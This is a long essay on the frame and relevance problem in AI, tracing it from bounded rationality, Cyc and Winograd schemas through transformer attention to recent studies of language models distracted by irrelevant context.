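Herbert Simon's idea of bounded rationality suggests giving up the search for everything relevant. People have limited time and memory, so they use shortcuts and settle for a choice that is good enough. A robot could do the same by considering only the ten most likely side effects of a plan and then acting.

Fodor answered that this doesn't explain how to draw the limit. Wheeler (2008), in *Cognition in Context*, developed the objection into a dilemma. If the robot chooses a different short cut for each situation, it needs to know which one suits the current one, and that is another judgement of relevance. If it always uses the same short cut, it will leave things out, but there seems to be no reason why they should be the irrelevant ones.

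The second half of the dilemma is weaker than the first. A fixed shortcut can work well if evolution or learning has matched it to the world. People turn towards sudden noises without first judging whether they are relevant, and sudden noises matter more often than steady ones. Dan Sperber and Deirdre Wilson based their answer to Fodor on this kind of match.

In *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (1996), Sperber and Wilson began by rejecting Fodor's standard of rationality. Suppose you are cooking for Granny and decide on osso buco, a veal dish. You remember that she likes Italian food, praises a restaurant known for osso buco, and complains that you always serve her kedgeree. You forget that she once said good veal was impossible to find. Your decision is still reasonable. Nobody considers all the relevant evidence, so a theory of thought doesn't have to explain how people do it.

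Steven Pinker made the related point in *So How Does the Mind Work* that Fodor had modeled thinking on science, which is the work of whole communities over many centuries. Everyday common sense achieves much less.

Sperber and Wilson then defined information as more relevant the more it affects what a person believes and the less mental effort it takes to process. In their example, a lottery has prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000. If you hold a ticket, you might hear that your prize is $500, or only that you have won one of the three prizes. The first message is more relevant because you learn more from it for no extra effort.

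It is also more relevant than a riddle that supports the same conclusions. In the riddle, exactly one of two statements is true: the $500 prize isn't yours, or 49 isn't the square root of 2207. It takes some effort to work out that 49 squared is 2401, so the second statement is true, the first is false, and you have won $500.

Since a mind can't test every combination of facts to find the most relevant one, Sperber and Wilson suggested that it begins with whatever is easiest to notice and remember. This works only if what is easy to notice and remember also tends to be important, and they argued that evolution and learning have made it so. For example, people attend more to moving objects than to still ones, and seeing a snake reminds them of what they know about snakes.

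This gives Hamlet a way to stop thinking. Several lines of thought compete for a person's attention at any time. A line of thought gets more effort while it keeps producing results and loses it if it produces nothing for a short time. The mind only has to respond to rises and falls in effect and effort, without calculating any values.

Sperber and Wilson also had an answer to the fridgeon. Learning that every particle has become a fridgeon changes a huge number of beliefs, but nothing further follows from any of them. The fact that some food is in a fridge, by contrast, implies that it will keep longer, which affects what to cook. Sperber and Wilson therefore expected minds to favour concepts that support further conclusions.

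They admitted that they hadn't solved Fodor's problem as he defined it, and they doubted that it was well posed. They also had no theory of memory of their own, so they couldn't explain in detail why the right facts are usually easy to recall. Their account seems right about ordinary thinking, and it also predicts ordinary mistakes, because a mind that follows the easiest path will sometimes give up too early on a valuable line of thought. An assistant built this way would probably move the budget meeting, because the invitation is easier to find than the director's message.

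### Robots that look again

Rodney Brooks of MIT tried to avoid the problem by having robots store much less. In the usual design, a robot planned from an internal description of its surroundings, which went out of date whenever something moved. From 1986, Brooks argued that "the best model of the world is the world itself", and built robots that kept checking their sensors instead. If someone moves a chair, such a robot senses it in its new place and steers around it, with no stored record to correct.

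This works for chairs, which a robot can sense when it needs to, but less well for consequences that haven't happened yet. If R1 had looked at the wagon after pulling it out, it would have seen the bomb, but too late. A robot also can't look at the finance director's plans for Wednesday.

Dreyfus considered Brooks's approach an important advance but raised a different objection in his 2007 paper *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*. Brooks's robots responded only to a few fixed features of their surroundings that their designer had chosen. They were like ants, and they didn't learn. Brooks later joined Dennett in a project to build a humanoid robot called Cog, which was supposed to speak, handle objects and explore. According to Dreyfus, Cog achieved none of its goals and ended up in a museum. Dennett told him that the project had made progress on all of them, but more slowly than expected, and blamed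 a shortage of graduate students.

Phil Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, drew partly on a talk Dreyfus gave there about the philosopher Martin Heidegger. Heidegger had argued that people absorbed in a task don't first perceive objects and then work out what they are for. Someone leaving a room, for example, usually goes out without thinking about the door. Agre and Chapman's program, Pengi, played a computer game in which the player and some penguins kick deadly blocks of ice at each other.

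Pengi represents things by their role in what it is doing, such as a block close enough to kick, so it doesn't need a name and a description for every block. Different blocks can fill this role at different moments, and whenever one does, the same rule triggers the kick. Agre called such representations *deictic*, after words such as "this" and "here", whose reference depends on the situation.

Pengi thus connects the description of an object directly to its use. But Agre and Chapman decided beforehand which roles could matter in the game and what the program should do about each, so Pengi can't detect that something new has become important. Dreyfus concluded that both Brooks and Agre "finesse rather than solve the frame problem". The verdict is fair, although Agre never claimed to be building anything like a human being.

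### Freeman's rabbits

Dreyfus saw more promise in the work of Walter Freeman, a neuroscientist who recorded brain activity in rabbits as they smelled things. A hungry rabbit sniffs around until it finds food. Finding food strengthens the connections between neurons that were active together in its olfactory bulb, the part of the brain that first receives signals from the nose. The next time the rabbit is hungry and smells something similar, the whole bulb settles into a characteristic pattern of activity.

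Freeman described this settling in terms of *attractors*. A ball dropped into a bowl rolls to the bottom, the attractor, wherever it starts. In the same way, many slightly different smells can lead the bulb to the same pattern. Experience forms many such bowls in a brain, and together they make up a landscape. The landscape collapses and forms again with each sniff, so the rabbit isn't stuck with its previous response.

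Freeman concluded from two findings that a pattern reflects what a smell means to the animal, given its history and present needs, rather than being a stored description of the smell. When a rabbit learned a new smell, its patterns for all the other smells shifted as well. And a pattern lasted only a few days, even when the smell and the conditions of the experiment stayed the same. On Dreyfus's reading, the smell of a carrot directly prepares the rabbit to eat the carrot or carry it off, without the rabbit first identifying it, looking up facts about carrots and deciding which of them matter.

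Dreyfus thought people respond to relevance in much the same way. A teacher ignores most of what is in a classroom, but when it gets too warm, the teacher feels drawn to open the windows. The teacher also takes for granted that writing "open windows" on the blackboard won't open them. On this account, people react to a change if similar changes have mattered before, and assume the rest is unaffected unless they have learned otherwise from experience.

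That may well be right for warm classrooms, but it is harder to see how it explains the bettor in Dreyfus's racehorse example, who has never met an allergic horse yet recognizes at once that the allergy matters. Dreyfus wrote that this ability "seems magical" if anything can be relevant to anything else, and that Freeman's model removes the mystery. The model shows how past success can shape a response to a smell, but not how a person connects two facts that have never mattered together before. Freeman didn't claim to know in detail how the strengthened connections produce an attractor.

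Dreyfus acknowledged another gap. Things matter to people because of their bodies, needs, pleasures and culture, so he thought a program would need a model of all these before it could learn to act intelligently in the human world. He saw no chance of anyone building such a model.

He also insisted that a successful theory must give no basic role to inner representations. Salay, in *Why Dreyfus' Frame Problem Argument Cannot Justify Anti-Representational AI*, argues that this goes too far. Dreyfus's argument counts against systems that first store facts without context and then have to work out what they mean in the present case, but it doesn't rule out representations that a system forms by interacting with its surroundings. I think Salay is right, and Wheeler's examples support the point.

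### Changing contexts

Wheeler divided the relevance problem into two questions: how a machine can act fluidly within a single context, and how it can move between contexts when there is no fixed list of them. He thought robotics had made good progress on the first, and his main example was Barbara Webb's robot model of a female cricket looking for a mate.

A female cricket finds a male of her own species by his song. Her eardrum vibrates more strongly on the side nearer the sound, so she can reach him by turning towards that side. Two nerve cells, one for each ear, pass the signal on to her legs. They respond properly only to the rhythm of the right song, so other sounds don't steer her, and she never has to pick out the song and judge that it is relevant.

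Wheeler's other example is a robot, built by Nicolas Franceschini and colleagues, that moves to a light while avoiding obstacles. As it moves, it builds a temporary map from the apparent motion of edges and uses the map to choose its next heading. The map records only the directions to avoid, not what the obstacles are or their shape. The map is a representation, but it already fits the task, so the robot doesn't need a further step to work out the map's relevance.

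Neither machine could do anything else. A thousand such mechanisms would handle a thousand kinds of situation, but Wheeler recognized that this wouldn't explain how people cope with new ones. To explain that, he looked to systems whose parts continually change how the other parts work. He described artificial neural networks called GasNets, in which simulated gases spread through the network and change the behaviour of whole groups of neurons. A small GasNet can reorganize itself as it runs.

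Researchers had used GasNets to control robots in simple homing and discrimination tasks, and Wheeler admitted that the evidence was "far from decisive". A system must be able to reorganize itself to deal with new contexts, but it could just as easily reorganize itself in a useless way. Wheeler expected evolution or learning to tune these changes, but did not show how the tuning would carry over to a context that neither had prepared the system for.

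Murray Shanahan and the psychologist Bernard Baars had proposed a different arrangement in 2005, based on *global workspace theory*, Baars's account of how the brain combines the work of many specialized processes. These processes run at the same time, each on its own kind of information, and compete to put something into a shared workspace. Whatever wins becomes available to all of them and may lead another process to contribute next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a way to spread the work of judging relevance across the specialized processes, so that no central process has to do it alone.

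In Dennett's story, one specialist might deal with things on moving vehicles and another with explosives. When the plan to pull out the wagon enters the workspace, the first could add that everything on the wagon will move too, and the second could add that this includes the bomb. Neither step requires R1D1 to finish working out whether the walls will change colour. The arrangement can also combine information from distant subjects, which Fodor thought a computational theory couldn't explain.

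Each specialist still has to recognize when something in the workspace is relevant to it, and the competition has to favour the most important contribution. An assistant's deadline specialist might detect that moving the budget meeting conflicts with the finance director's request. But if the calendar specialist responds sooner or more strongly, the assistant will move the meeting before taking the conflict into account.

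## 1984 to 2019: common sense entered by hand, and the first assistants

Reiter's axioms, Minsky's frames and the specialists in a global workspace all need somebody to supply their knowledge. Most researchers wrote just enough of it for a demonstration. In 1984 Douglas Lenat started Cyc, a project in Austin, Texas, to write down the rest. He believed programs were failing mainly because they had so little knowledge, and that better methods of reasoning wouldn't help much until they had more.

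### The bet on knowledge

The successful programs of the 1970s were expert systems, which applied specialists' rules to a narrow subject such as blood infections. *Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006) describes mistakes these programs made. One approved a car loan for an 18-year-old who claimed to have held the same job for twenty years. Another, which diagnosed skin diseases, was asked about the rust on a 1969 Chevrolet and concluded that the patient had measles. The programs lacked the everyday knowledge that people can't have worked for longer than they have been alive and that cars don't catch diseases.

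Lenat's team wanted to give Cyc the common-sense knowledge that writers take for granted. A reader who learns that President Lincoln was assassinated also knows that he wasn't president two months later, and that the assassin was on the same continent at the time. Lenat thought a program would struggle to learn such things by reading, because it would need common sense to understand the text and because facts like "once people die, they stay dead" seldom appear in print. People would therefore have to enter the first million or so facts by hand. After that, he expected Cyc to learn increasingly from text and eventually to make its own discoveries.

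According to Copeland's *CYC*, the project had an initial budget of $50 million, and Lenat and his collaborator R. V. Guha gave it a 50 to 60 per cent chance of success. It passed 100,000 rules in 1989. Lenat's *CYC* (1995) reported about 100,000 general concepts and a million handwritten axioms, the product of a person-century of work. Digital Watch's *Limits of Rule-Based AI*, published after Lenat's death in August 2023, puts the total at over 25 million rules.

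Cyc's 25 million rules are well above the million facts that Minsky thought in 1968 would be enough, provided they were properly organized, though rules and facts are different units. Organization proved to be the harder part for Cyc too.

### How Cyc stores a fact

Cyc began with frames and slots. The team soon found that it couldn't use them to express general statements about all mammals, or beliefs such as Joe's belief that Tom's birthday is tomorrow. It switched to CycL, an extended form of first-order logic, much as Hayes might have advised. Cycorp, the company that took over the project in the 1990s, defines a simple CycL statement as a list that starts with a predicate, followed by the things it applies to:

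(isa Lenat ArtificialIntelligenceResearcher)

(genls ArtificialIntelligenceResearcher ComputerScientist)

The first line means that Lenat is an AI researcher, and the second that AI researchers are a kind of computer scientist. Each statement has one of five truth values: true without exception, true by default, unknown, false by default, or false without exception. For example, the statement that you can't see other people's hearts is true only by default, because surgeons can. When Cyc finds arguments on both sides of a question, it weighs them and, other things being equal, gives more weight to a rule without exceptions than to a default.

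To answer questions quickly, Cyc keeps a second copy of its knowledge in forms suited to particular kinds of inference. Yuret (1997), in *Epistemological level / heuristic level distinction*, traces this arrangement to McCarthy and Hayes, who separated what a program knows from how it finds an answer. If someone asks whether any ducks are elk, a special procedure checks the tree of animal categories instead of proving a theorem. Cyc had dozens of these procedures. But as Yuret points out, they depend on the form of a statement, so they can't help Cyc decide which subject is relevant.

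Copeland argued that Cyc also had trouble with the logical frame problem. Guha had proposed a way to deal with the Yale shooting problem, in which someone loads a gun, waits and shoots. Cyc would compare the possible stories and choose the one with the fewest changes that had no possible cause in its knowledge base. The knowledge base includes the fact that shooting people can kill them, so the death has a possible cause. If it includes nothing that could unload the gun during the wait, Cyc correctly chooses the story in which the victim dies. But anyone with common sense knows that a person can take the bullets out. Once that fact is added, the death and the unloading both have possible causes, and the method no longer gives an answer.

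One could repair the method by requiring the cause to occur in the story, which is close to what Reiter's axioms do. The objection is still awkward for a project that relied on adding knowledge, because here adding a true fact makes the program worse.

### Relevance rules and microtheories

Lenat knew that a program tends to slow down as it acquires more facts to search. His plan, which Dreyfus quotes, was for the team to wait until Cyc was slow to find useful connections, study what further knowledge people use to avoid such long searches, and enter that too. Dreyfus replied that rules about relevance are more facts, so they could easily make the search longer.

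The University of Houston handout from January 1998 reports that Lenat's relevance rules failed after the team had written more than 1,000 of them, but gives no source for the number. According to Lenat's *The Dimensions of Context-Space* (1998), however, Cyc did use explicit rules to decide which part of a problem to work on next and how long to spend before giving up. Lenat thought these rules made Cyc's reasoning faster and more sensible, but that a huge number of them might be prohibitive. He wanted to keep Cyc from doing what R1D1 did in Dennett's story. For example, a program considering whether Iran might use biological weapons shouldn't stop to work out whether Nelson Mandela is a piece of lawn furniture.

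Cyc's other method was to divide its knowledge into local contexts called microtheories. The team introduced them in 1989, when it could no longer fit every fact into one consistent world. A father may tell his child that Dracula is a vampire and, a moment later, that there are no vampires. Cyc can store both statements if one belongs to a microtheory about fiction and the other to one about the real world, because only statements within the same microtheory have to be consistent. Cyc can also save time by consulting only the microtheories relevant to a question.

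A microtheory also lets people state shared assumptions once. Lenat's example is the rule "If it's raining outside, carry an umbrella". He listed more than twenty conditions that the rule depends on, including that the person isn't a baby, has a free hand and isn't about to run a marathon, that the wind is below hurricane strength, and that the rain isn't the ammonia rain of Venus. This is the qualification problem again, and Lenat warned that people always wrongly believe they have found the last condition. With a microtheory for ordinary life, people can leave out most of these conditions until one causes a mistake.

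Cyc had difficulty using facts from a different microtheory. For example, a microtheory about infantry combat might assume that everyone is male and include the rule that almost everyone over 30 has a wife. Before using this rule in a more general military context, Cyc would have to change "everyone" to "every man". Such conversions took so much computing that the team allowed only trivial ones. Cyc could therefore miss a conclusion when the rule was in one microtheory and the fact it needed was in another. Choosing the right microtheory for each statement was also slow and distracting for the people entering knowledge, and a wrong choice could keep Cyc from finding the statement when it was needed.

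By 1998 Lenat considered this first version inadequate. He proposed placing each statement in a twelve-dimensional space, with dimensions including time, place, culture, topic and level of detail, so that Cyc could work out where the statement applied. This might make conversions easier, but Cyc would still have to find the right region of the space for each new question. Lenat listed deciding the context of a question among the problems of the first version, and it is a practical form of Dreyfus's regress of contexts. In 2006 Panton and colleagues still wrote that for some problems Cyc "knows, or is told" which microtheories to consult, and when a person tells it, that person has judged what is relevant.

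For the budget meeting, a microtheory about calendars would keep an assistant from considering irrelevant facts, such as those about vampires. But the assistant would also miss the finance director's message unless someone had made the deadlines in colleagues' emails available in that microtheory.

### An assistant that plans ahead

Cyc's builders hoped to use this knowledge in an assistant that would notice what its user was doing and carry out the next task before anyone asked. Their main example was a researcher going to a conference.

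While the researcher decides whether to submit a paper, the assistant looks up the deadline, because that is more useful at this point than organizing old files. Once a trip seems likely, it compares the researcher's activities with a script, a stored outline of how a business trip usually goes, including arriving in the city, staying somewhere and attending to the business. The assistant uses general knowledge about time, places and what it means to attend an event to infer that the researcher will need a hotel near the conference on those dates. It checks for a booking and looks up transport.

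It then considers what could go wrong. It works backwards from the idea of a scheduling problem to possible causes, such as another interesting conference in the same week or a planned vacation, and ranks them by relevance. An assistant that could do this reliably might well find the finance director's message. It would have a reason to check who a later meeting could inconvenience, even if nobody had written a rule about budget meetings.

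In 2006 this was mostly a plan. The team had built a system that searched the web for missing facts and used common sense to reject bad readings. For instance, Cyc wouldn't conclude from the words "Lenat is a prime example" that he worked as a prime number. Depending on the subject, 50 to 70 per cent of the facts it collected were correct, but it found what it was looking for only 8 to 20 per cent of the time. The team also had programs propose about 150 general rules from facts about various subjects. Reviewers accepted 7.5 per cent as they stood and another 35 per cent after quick editing. Producing rules this way was about three times as fast as writing them by hand, but too unreliable for an assistant working alone.

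Recognizing what a user wanted was another problem. In one planned design, Cyc would compare a log of the user's actions with an ideal procedure. If the user read one of two search results and logged out, Cyc would record that they had neglected the other. Panton and colleagues admitted that the user might have found what they wanted.

Ten years later, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that the company Lucid was still developing a personal assistant with Cyc's general knowledge. The article suggested the assistant might resemble Siri but make fewer foolish mistakes. No assistant based on Cyc came into wide use.

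That is a poor result for the bet, but it doesn't show that knowledge was unimportant. Copeland had warned that the project might fail because the work was too difficult, which would leave open whether its basic assumptions were right. The aim is still being pursued. In *A Community-driven vision for a new Knowledge Resource for AI*, Chaudhri, Baru and colleagues (2025) again call for a broad store of knowledge of this kind.

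### Minsky's advice, and help from the public

Minsky (2000), in *Commonsense-Based Interfaces*, agreed with Lenat that computers needed much more common-sense knowledge. He argued that computers must know what people's jobs are to help them work, and what students understand and misunderstand to teach them. He criticized software that merely acted friendly, such as Microsoft's Bob, an animated character that most users abandoned because the system behind it could do so little.

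But Minsky didn't think one huge collection of logical statements would be enough. He argued that a program with only one way to represent a problem gets stuck when that way fails, whereas a person tries another. To understand why Jack is disappointed when his piggy bank makes no sound, a program might simulate coins in a box or recall a similar event, and Minsky wanted it to be able to do both. Singh gives the example of recognizing an apple. On Minsky's theory, this brings to mind the apple's colour, shape, taste and price, and when one might eat it, each represented in its own way.

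The program then has to choose among its representations. Minsky suggested starting with the number of causes in a problem and the size of their effects. Statistical methods or neural networks suit problems with many small causes, such as the millions of tiny forces with which a mattress holds up a sleeper. Logic can handle a few causes with large effects, like the four legs that support the bed. If many causes have large effects, usually no method works until someone finds a simpler description.

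This is sensible advice, but counting the causes requires knowing roughly what they are. Minsky expected a program to find relevant knowledge mainly by analogy with earlier situations, and for that it needs a good description of its goal. He had left much the same gap in 1974. An assistant that describes its task as "move a meeting" will retrieve other meetings it has moved, and in most of those cases nobody was waiting for figures.

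Minsky also considered recruiting millions of helpers online to gather knowledge from the web. Like Lenat, he objected that much common-sense knowledge had never been recorded because it seemed too obvious to mention. Open Mind Common Sense, a project led by Push Singh at MIT's Media Lab, asked the public to write it down. From 2000, volunteers typed everyday facts into a website in plain English, often by completing a sentence about what an object is for or what people do with it. They contributed roughly 450,000 statements in about two years. Researchers later turned many of these into ConceptNet, a network of concepts joined by relations such as "is used for".

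Volunteers needed no training in logic, so the collection grew much faster than Cyc had. They wrote vaguer statements and usually didn't specify when these held. A program could learn from the statements that people use umbrellas in the rain, but had even less help than Cyc had in recognizing exceptions.

### Siri and Alexa

The assistants that millions of people actually used in the 2010s needed very little common sense. Apple put Siri on the iPhone in 2011, and Amazon released Alexa in 2014. After converting speech to text, assistants of this kind typically handled a request in three steps:

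1. They classified it as one of a fixed set of tasks, such as playing a song, setting an alarm or moving an appointment.
2. They filled the slots for that task with words from the request, and asked about any required slot that was still empty.
3. They sent the result to a service, such as the calendar, which carried out the task.

For "Move Tuesday's budget meeting to Thursday", the task is to reschedule an event. The slots hold the event, the old day and the new day, and the time stays the same by default. This closely resembles Minsky's frames, which also have default values and raise a question when a slot is empty. But the assistant's form had only the slots that the calendar service needed, and nothing about what usually happens next or what to do when something doesn't fit.

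This worked well when the request contained everything that mattered, but failed when the right action depended on something the user hadn't said. If a user asked for an alarm at seven to catch a flight that left at half past six, the assistant would set the alarm, because the form for alarms had no slot for the flight. It would also move the budget meeting. Developers could add a check for either case, but they had to think of it first.

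In the 1980s Boris Katz of MIT built START, a system that answered questions in ordinary English, and his ideas contributed to later assistants. Interviewed for *The man who helped invent virtual assistants thinks they're doomed* (Knight, 2019), he said he was proud of Siri and Alexa but almost embarrassed by them, because they were "so incredibly stupid". He thought machine learning had succeeded with language largely because people keep saying the same things, so a program can find the patterns without understanding them. Babies see and touch things as they learn to talk, and Katz doubted that a machine could learn what it needed from text alone.

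His criticism fits the assistants of the time. The broader claim about text was a prediction, and a test based on pronouns could check part of it.

### A test that turns on one word

Katz illustrated the need for common sense with a robot that is helping someone pack. The person says, "This book would not fit in the red box because it is too small." Here "it" means the box, but if the last word were "big", "it" would mean the book. The two sentences have the same grammar, so the robot can't use grammar to work out which object is meant. It has to know that a thing fits in a container only if it is smaller than the space inside.

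Pairs like this are called Winograd schemas, after an example that Terry Winograd published in 1972. Panton and colleagues use a close variant, in which police arrest protesters because "they" feared violence or because "they" advocated it. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed using such pairs as a test of machine intelligence. Each question names two candidates for the pronoun, and changing one word reverses the answer, so a program that always chooses the first candidate gets exactly half of the questions right. Levesque also wanted the answers to be so obvious to people that they hardly notice there was a choice, and he wanted to exclude questions that a program could answer by counting which words often occur together.

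Before 2018, machines did badly on Winograd schemas and similar pronoun questions. The only public contest took place in 2016, and its first round used 60 of the similar questions, some with more than two candidate answers. The best program answered 58 per cent correctly, compared with about 45 per cent for random guessing. The second round, which would have used true Winograd schemas, never took place because no program reached the 90 per cent required to enter it. Language models began to improve on these scores in 2018.

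Even a perfect score would show only part of what an assistant needs. The question about the red box mentions both the book and the box, and the program is told to choose between them. An assistant asked to move the budget meeting would have to consider the finance director, whom the request doesn't mention.

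## 2018 to 2026: background knowledge learned from text

The language models that began to make progress on Winograd schemas in 2018 learned a good deal of common sense from print. A language model is a program that learns to predict words from a very large collection of text, and nobody gives it a list of facts about umbrellas or birthday parties. Lenat and Minsky had both thought that people would have to write common sense down for machines, because most of it was too obvious to appear in print.

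### Defaults that nobody stated

To train a language model, software gives it a passage with the next word missing, and the model assigns a probability to every word in its vocabulary. The software then slightly adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the word that actually came next more probable. It repeats this step a vast number of times. Some early models, such as Google's BERT (2018), filled gaps inside a sentence instead of predicting the next word, but they learned in much the same way.

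Suppose a story about a party continues "Jack blew out the". The next word is probably "candles", and a model can predict this reliably only if its parameters somehow reflect what happens at parties. It can learn this without any text stating that birthday cakes have candles. A model can also learn that people who die stay dead, which was Lenat's example of a fact that seldom appears in print. Characters who die in one chapter rarely act in the next, so a model that gave this a high probability would keep making bad predictions, and training would correct it. Ghost stories are an exception, but other words usually show that a story is about ghosts.

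A model can also learn something like the law of inertia by predicting text. If a character paints a chair blue and carries it into the garden, later sentences will call the chair blue more often than green. The model can learn this, along with exceptions such as pots of paint, without frame axioms. But it learns only a tendency, which, unlike Reiter's axioms, doesn't guarantee the right conclusion.

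These expectations resemble the default assumptions in Minsky's frames because they supply what the text leaves out and can be displaced by better evidence. For example, if the story is about a racing driver, "tyre" may become more likely than "candles".

The model, though, has no party frame with separate slots for the host and the cake, and no explicit test of whether a frame fits. Its knowledge of parties is spread over parameters that also affect its predictions about weddings and funerals. The model doesn't have to find a frame before using it, so it avoids the retrieval problem that Minsky left open. It can also combine what it has learned about parties and hospitals when a story describes a party in a hospital. But a bad fit may go unnoticed, because the model produces some continuation even for a situation unlike anything in its training. A programmer also can't simply look up a wrong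 default and correct it, as Cyc's editors could.

### The end of the Winograd test

According to *Generalised Winograd Schema and its Contextuality* (2023), the first system to beat chance on the standard set of 285 Winograd sentences scored 57.1 per cent in 2018. *The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports scores of 72.5 per cent in May 2019 and 90.1 per cent that November, on a slightly smaller set. The 2019 systems were language models with extra training on similar pronoun questions.

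Two of Kocijan's co-authors, Ernest Davis and Leora Morgenstern, had helped Levesque develop the test, but they didn't think the machines had acquired common sense. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter had warned Davis in 2011 that engineers would find clever techniques for this narrow type of problem.

Levesque banned questions that could be answered by counting how often words appear together, but this gave only limited protection. The ban ruled out, for example, a sentence in which a racecar zooms past a school bus because "it" is going so fast, since "racecar" and "fast" often appear together. But the designers never settled which collection of text to count in, and a language model can pick up much subtler regularities than a simple count can.

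The scores still bear on Katz's doubt that a machine could learn what it needed from text alone. Text was evidently enough for questions about books that don't fit in boxes. The scores are weaker evidence about common sense in general, because the questions are all of one kind.

### Attention as graded relevance

*Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer, the design most language models have used since 2018. The transformer's central operation, attention, determines how much each word in a text contributes to the model's interpretation of another word.

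For every word, the model computes three lists of numbers. The *query* represents roughly what kind of information would help to interpret the word, the *key* represents what kind of information the word offers to others, and the *value* is the information itself. The model combines them as follows:

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d_k) V

Q, K and V are tables of queries, keys and values, with one row for each word, and d_k is the number of entries in a key. The product QKᵀ scores every pair of words, with a higher score when the query of one more closely matches the key of the other. Dividing by √d_k keeps the scores from becoming too large. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each of a word's scores and divides each result by their total, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The model uses these weights to take a weighted average of the values.

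Take the three words "the pig pen", where "pen" could mean an enclosure or a writing tool, as in Bar-Hillel's sentence about the toy box. Suppose that the query for "pen" is (2, 0, 1, 0). With invented keys of four entries each, so that √d_k is 2, the weights come out like this:

| Word | Key | Query × key | Divided by 2 | *e* to that power | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | (0, 1, 0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 |
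| pig | (2, 1, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.67 |
| pen | (0, 0, 2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 |

Each value in this example has two entries, the first for "enclosure" and the second for "writing tool". If "the" has the value (0, 0), "pig" has (1, 0) and "pen" has (0.5, 0.5), the mixture is about (0.79, 0.12), so "pen" means an enclosure. If "ink" replaces "pig", with the same key but the value (0, 1), the mixture becomes (0.12, 0.79) and the interpretation reverses, as it does when one word changes in a Winograd schema.

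In a real model the lists are much longer, training determines the numbers, and the entries have no such labels. The model repeats the operation in many parallel units, called attention heads, and in dozens of successive layers. Later layers can therefore revise a tentative reading of one word using tentative readings of the others. This is close to Papert's answer to Dreyfus, that a program can work out parts and whole together.

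Attention thus treats relevance as a matter of degree, whereas Dennett's R2D1 labelled each implication relevant or irrelevant. No weight is ever exactly zero, because *e* to any power is positive. In a model that writes text, each word draws only on itself and the words before it. The answer comes last, so it can draw on everything in the context window, the text the model can take into account at one time. A message from the finance director anywhere in the window could affect how the model handles a calendar request, much as Fodor thought any belief could bear on any other. A message outside the window has no effect, so something still has to choose what goes in.

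Attention examines everything to find what matters. In the standard design, each head computes a score for about half of the 10 billion pairs of words in a 100,000-word text. R2D1 also examined everything, but it worked through an open-ended supply of implications one at a time. A language model has a limited text, and its hardware can compute enormous numbers of scores at once.

Access to every word doesn't ensure that the attention weights reflect each word's importance. Training adjusts the weights to predict text better, and nobody checks each one. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) describes "attention sinks", words at the beginning of a text that receive a lot of weight even when their meaning is unimportant. The weights have to add up to 1, so they must go somewhere even if no earlier word is useful.

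### One irrelevant sentence

In *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models can ignore irrelevant information by adding a useless sentence to 100 easy arithmetic problems that the models could already solve. They varied the sentence's topic, the people it named and the size of the number in it, and tested 4,000 of the resulting problems. In one, Maria buys an $8 bar of soap every two months, and the model has to work out how much she spends on soap in a year. The answer is $48. When the problem also mentioned that Maria's neighbour buys shampoo every 10 months, the model answered $96 with one style of prompt and $960 with another.

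OpenAI's Codex model, prompted to reason step by step, solved 95 per cent of the original problems but only 72.4 per cent of those with an irrelevant sentence added. It got every tested version right for only 6 of the 100 problems. Added sentences on the same topic as the problem lowered its score more than unrelated ones, such as a sentence about somebody's shoe size. Telling it to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised the score to 77.8 per cent. When the model answered each altered problem 20 times, the correct answer was among the 20 in 99.7 per cent of cases, so it could nearly always do the arithmetic but didn't reliably ignore the added sentence.

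Researchers at Apple reported a similar effect in 2024. Adding an irrelevant clause reduced the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o from 94.9 to 63.0 per cent, and the researchers argued that language models match patterns instead of reasoning. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) repeated this test in March 2026, using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 to write 945 new problems because Apple hadn't released its altered ones. Accuracy at first fell by almost the same amount as in Apple's test.

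But many of the added clauses weren't clearly irrelevant. In one, officials had reviewed three of a basketball player's baskets and counted them as two points each instead of three, which could well change the total. Another model, GPT-5.5, classified only 117 of the 945 clauses as irrelevant. On those 117, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 lost at most two percentage points, which could have been chance.

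The repeat used the GPT-4o version that was current when Apple published, so its result doesn't show that models had improved since 2024. It suggests that Apple's test partly measured a sensible habit of treating whatever a questioner mentions as important. McCarthy's customer relied on the same convention in expecting a birdcage to have a top. One weakness of the repeat is that AI models decided which clauses were irrelevant. Claude Opus kept 36 per cent of the clauses instead of 12, although the losses were still close to zero.

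Other recent studies found larger effects. In *BanglaMATH* (2025), a test of school mathematics in Bangla, the scores of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 fell by about 20 per cent when 60 problems each contained two handwritten distractors. *Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) added distracting material to 11 existing tests, including some in which a model uses tools to serve customers. An unrelated document lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score by 9 per cent, from 77.8 to 70.8. Material written to resemble the question but not help answer it lowered the score by 38 per cent, to 48.0. These averages give extra weight to a model's worst results. With an ordinary average, the 38 per cent fall becomes about 29 per cent.

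Lee and colleagues also gave models search tools and calculators. The tools helped when there were no distractors but worsened results when there were, partly because the models treated the distractors as evidence. When a model answered wrongly, its attention was disproportionately on the distractors.

Qu and Gomes (2026), in *A Four-Stage Decomposition of Word-Problem Solving and Mechanistic Fragility*, traced such a mistake to particular attention heads in Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. They found that the model handles an arithmetic problem in four stages. It strips away the story, plans the operations, inserts the numbers, and calculates. If ducks lay 16 eggs and their owner uses 3, then 4, and sells the rest for $2 each, the model plans to subtract twice and multiply, inserts the numbers to get (16 − 3 − 4) × 2, and calculates 18.

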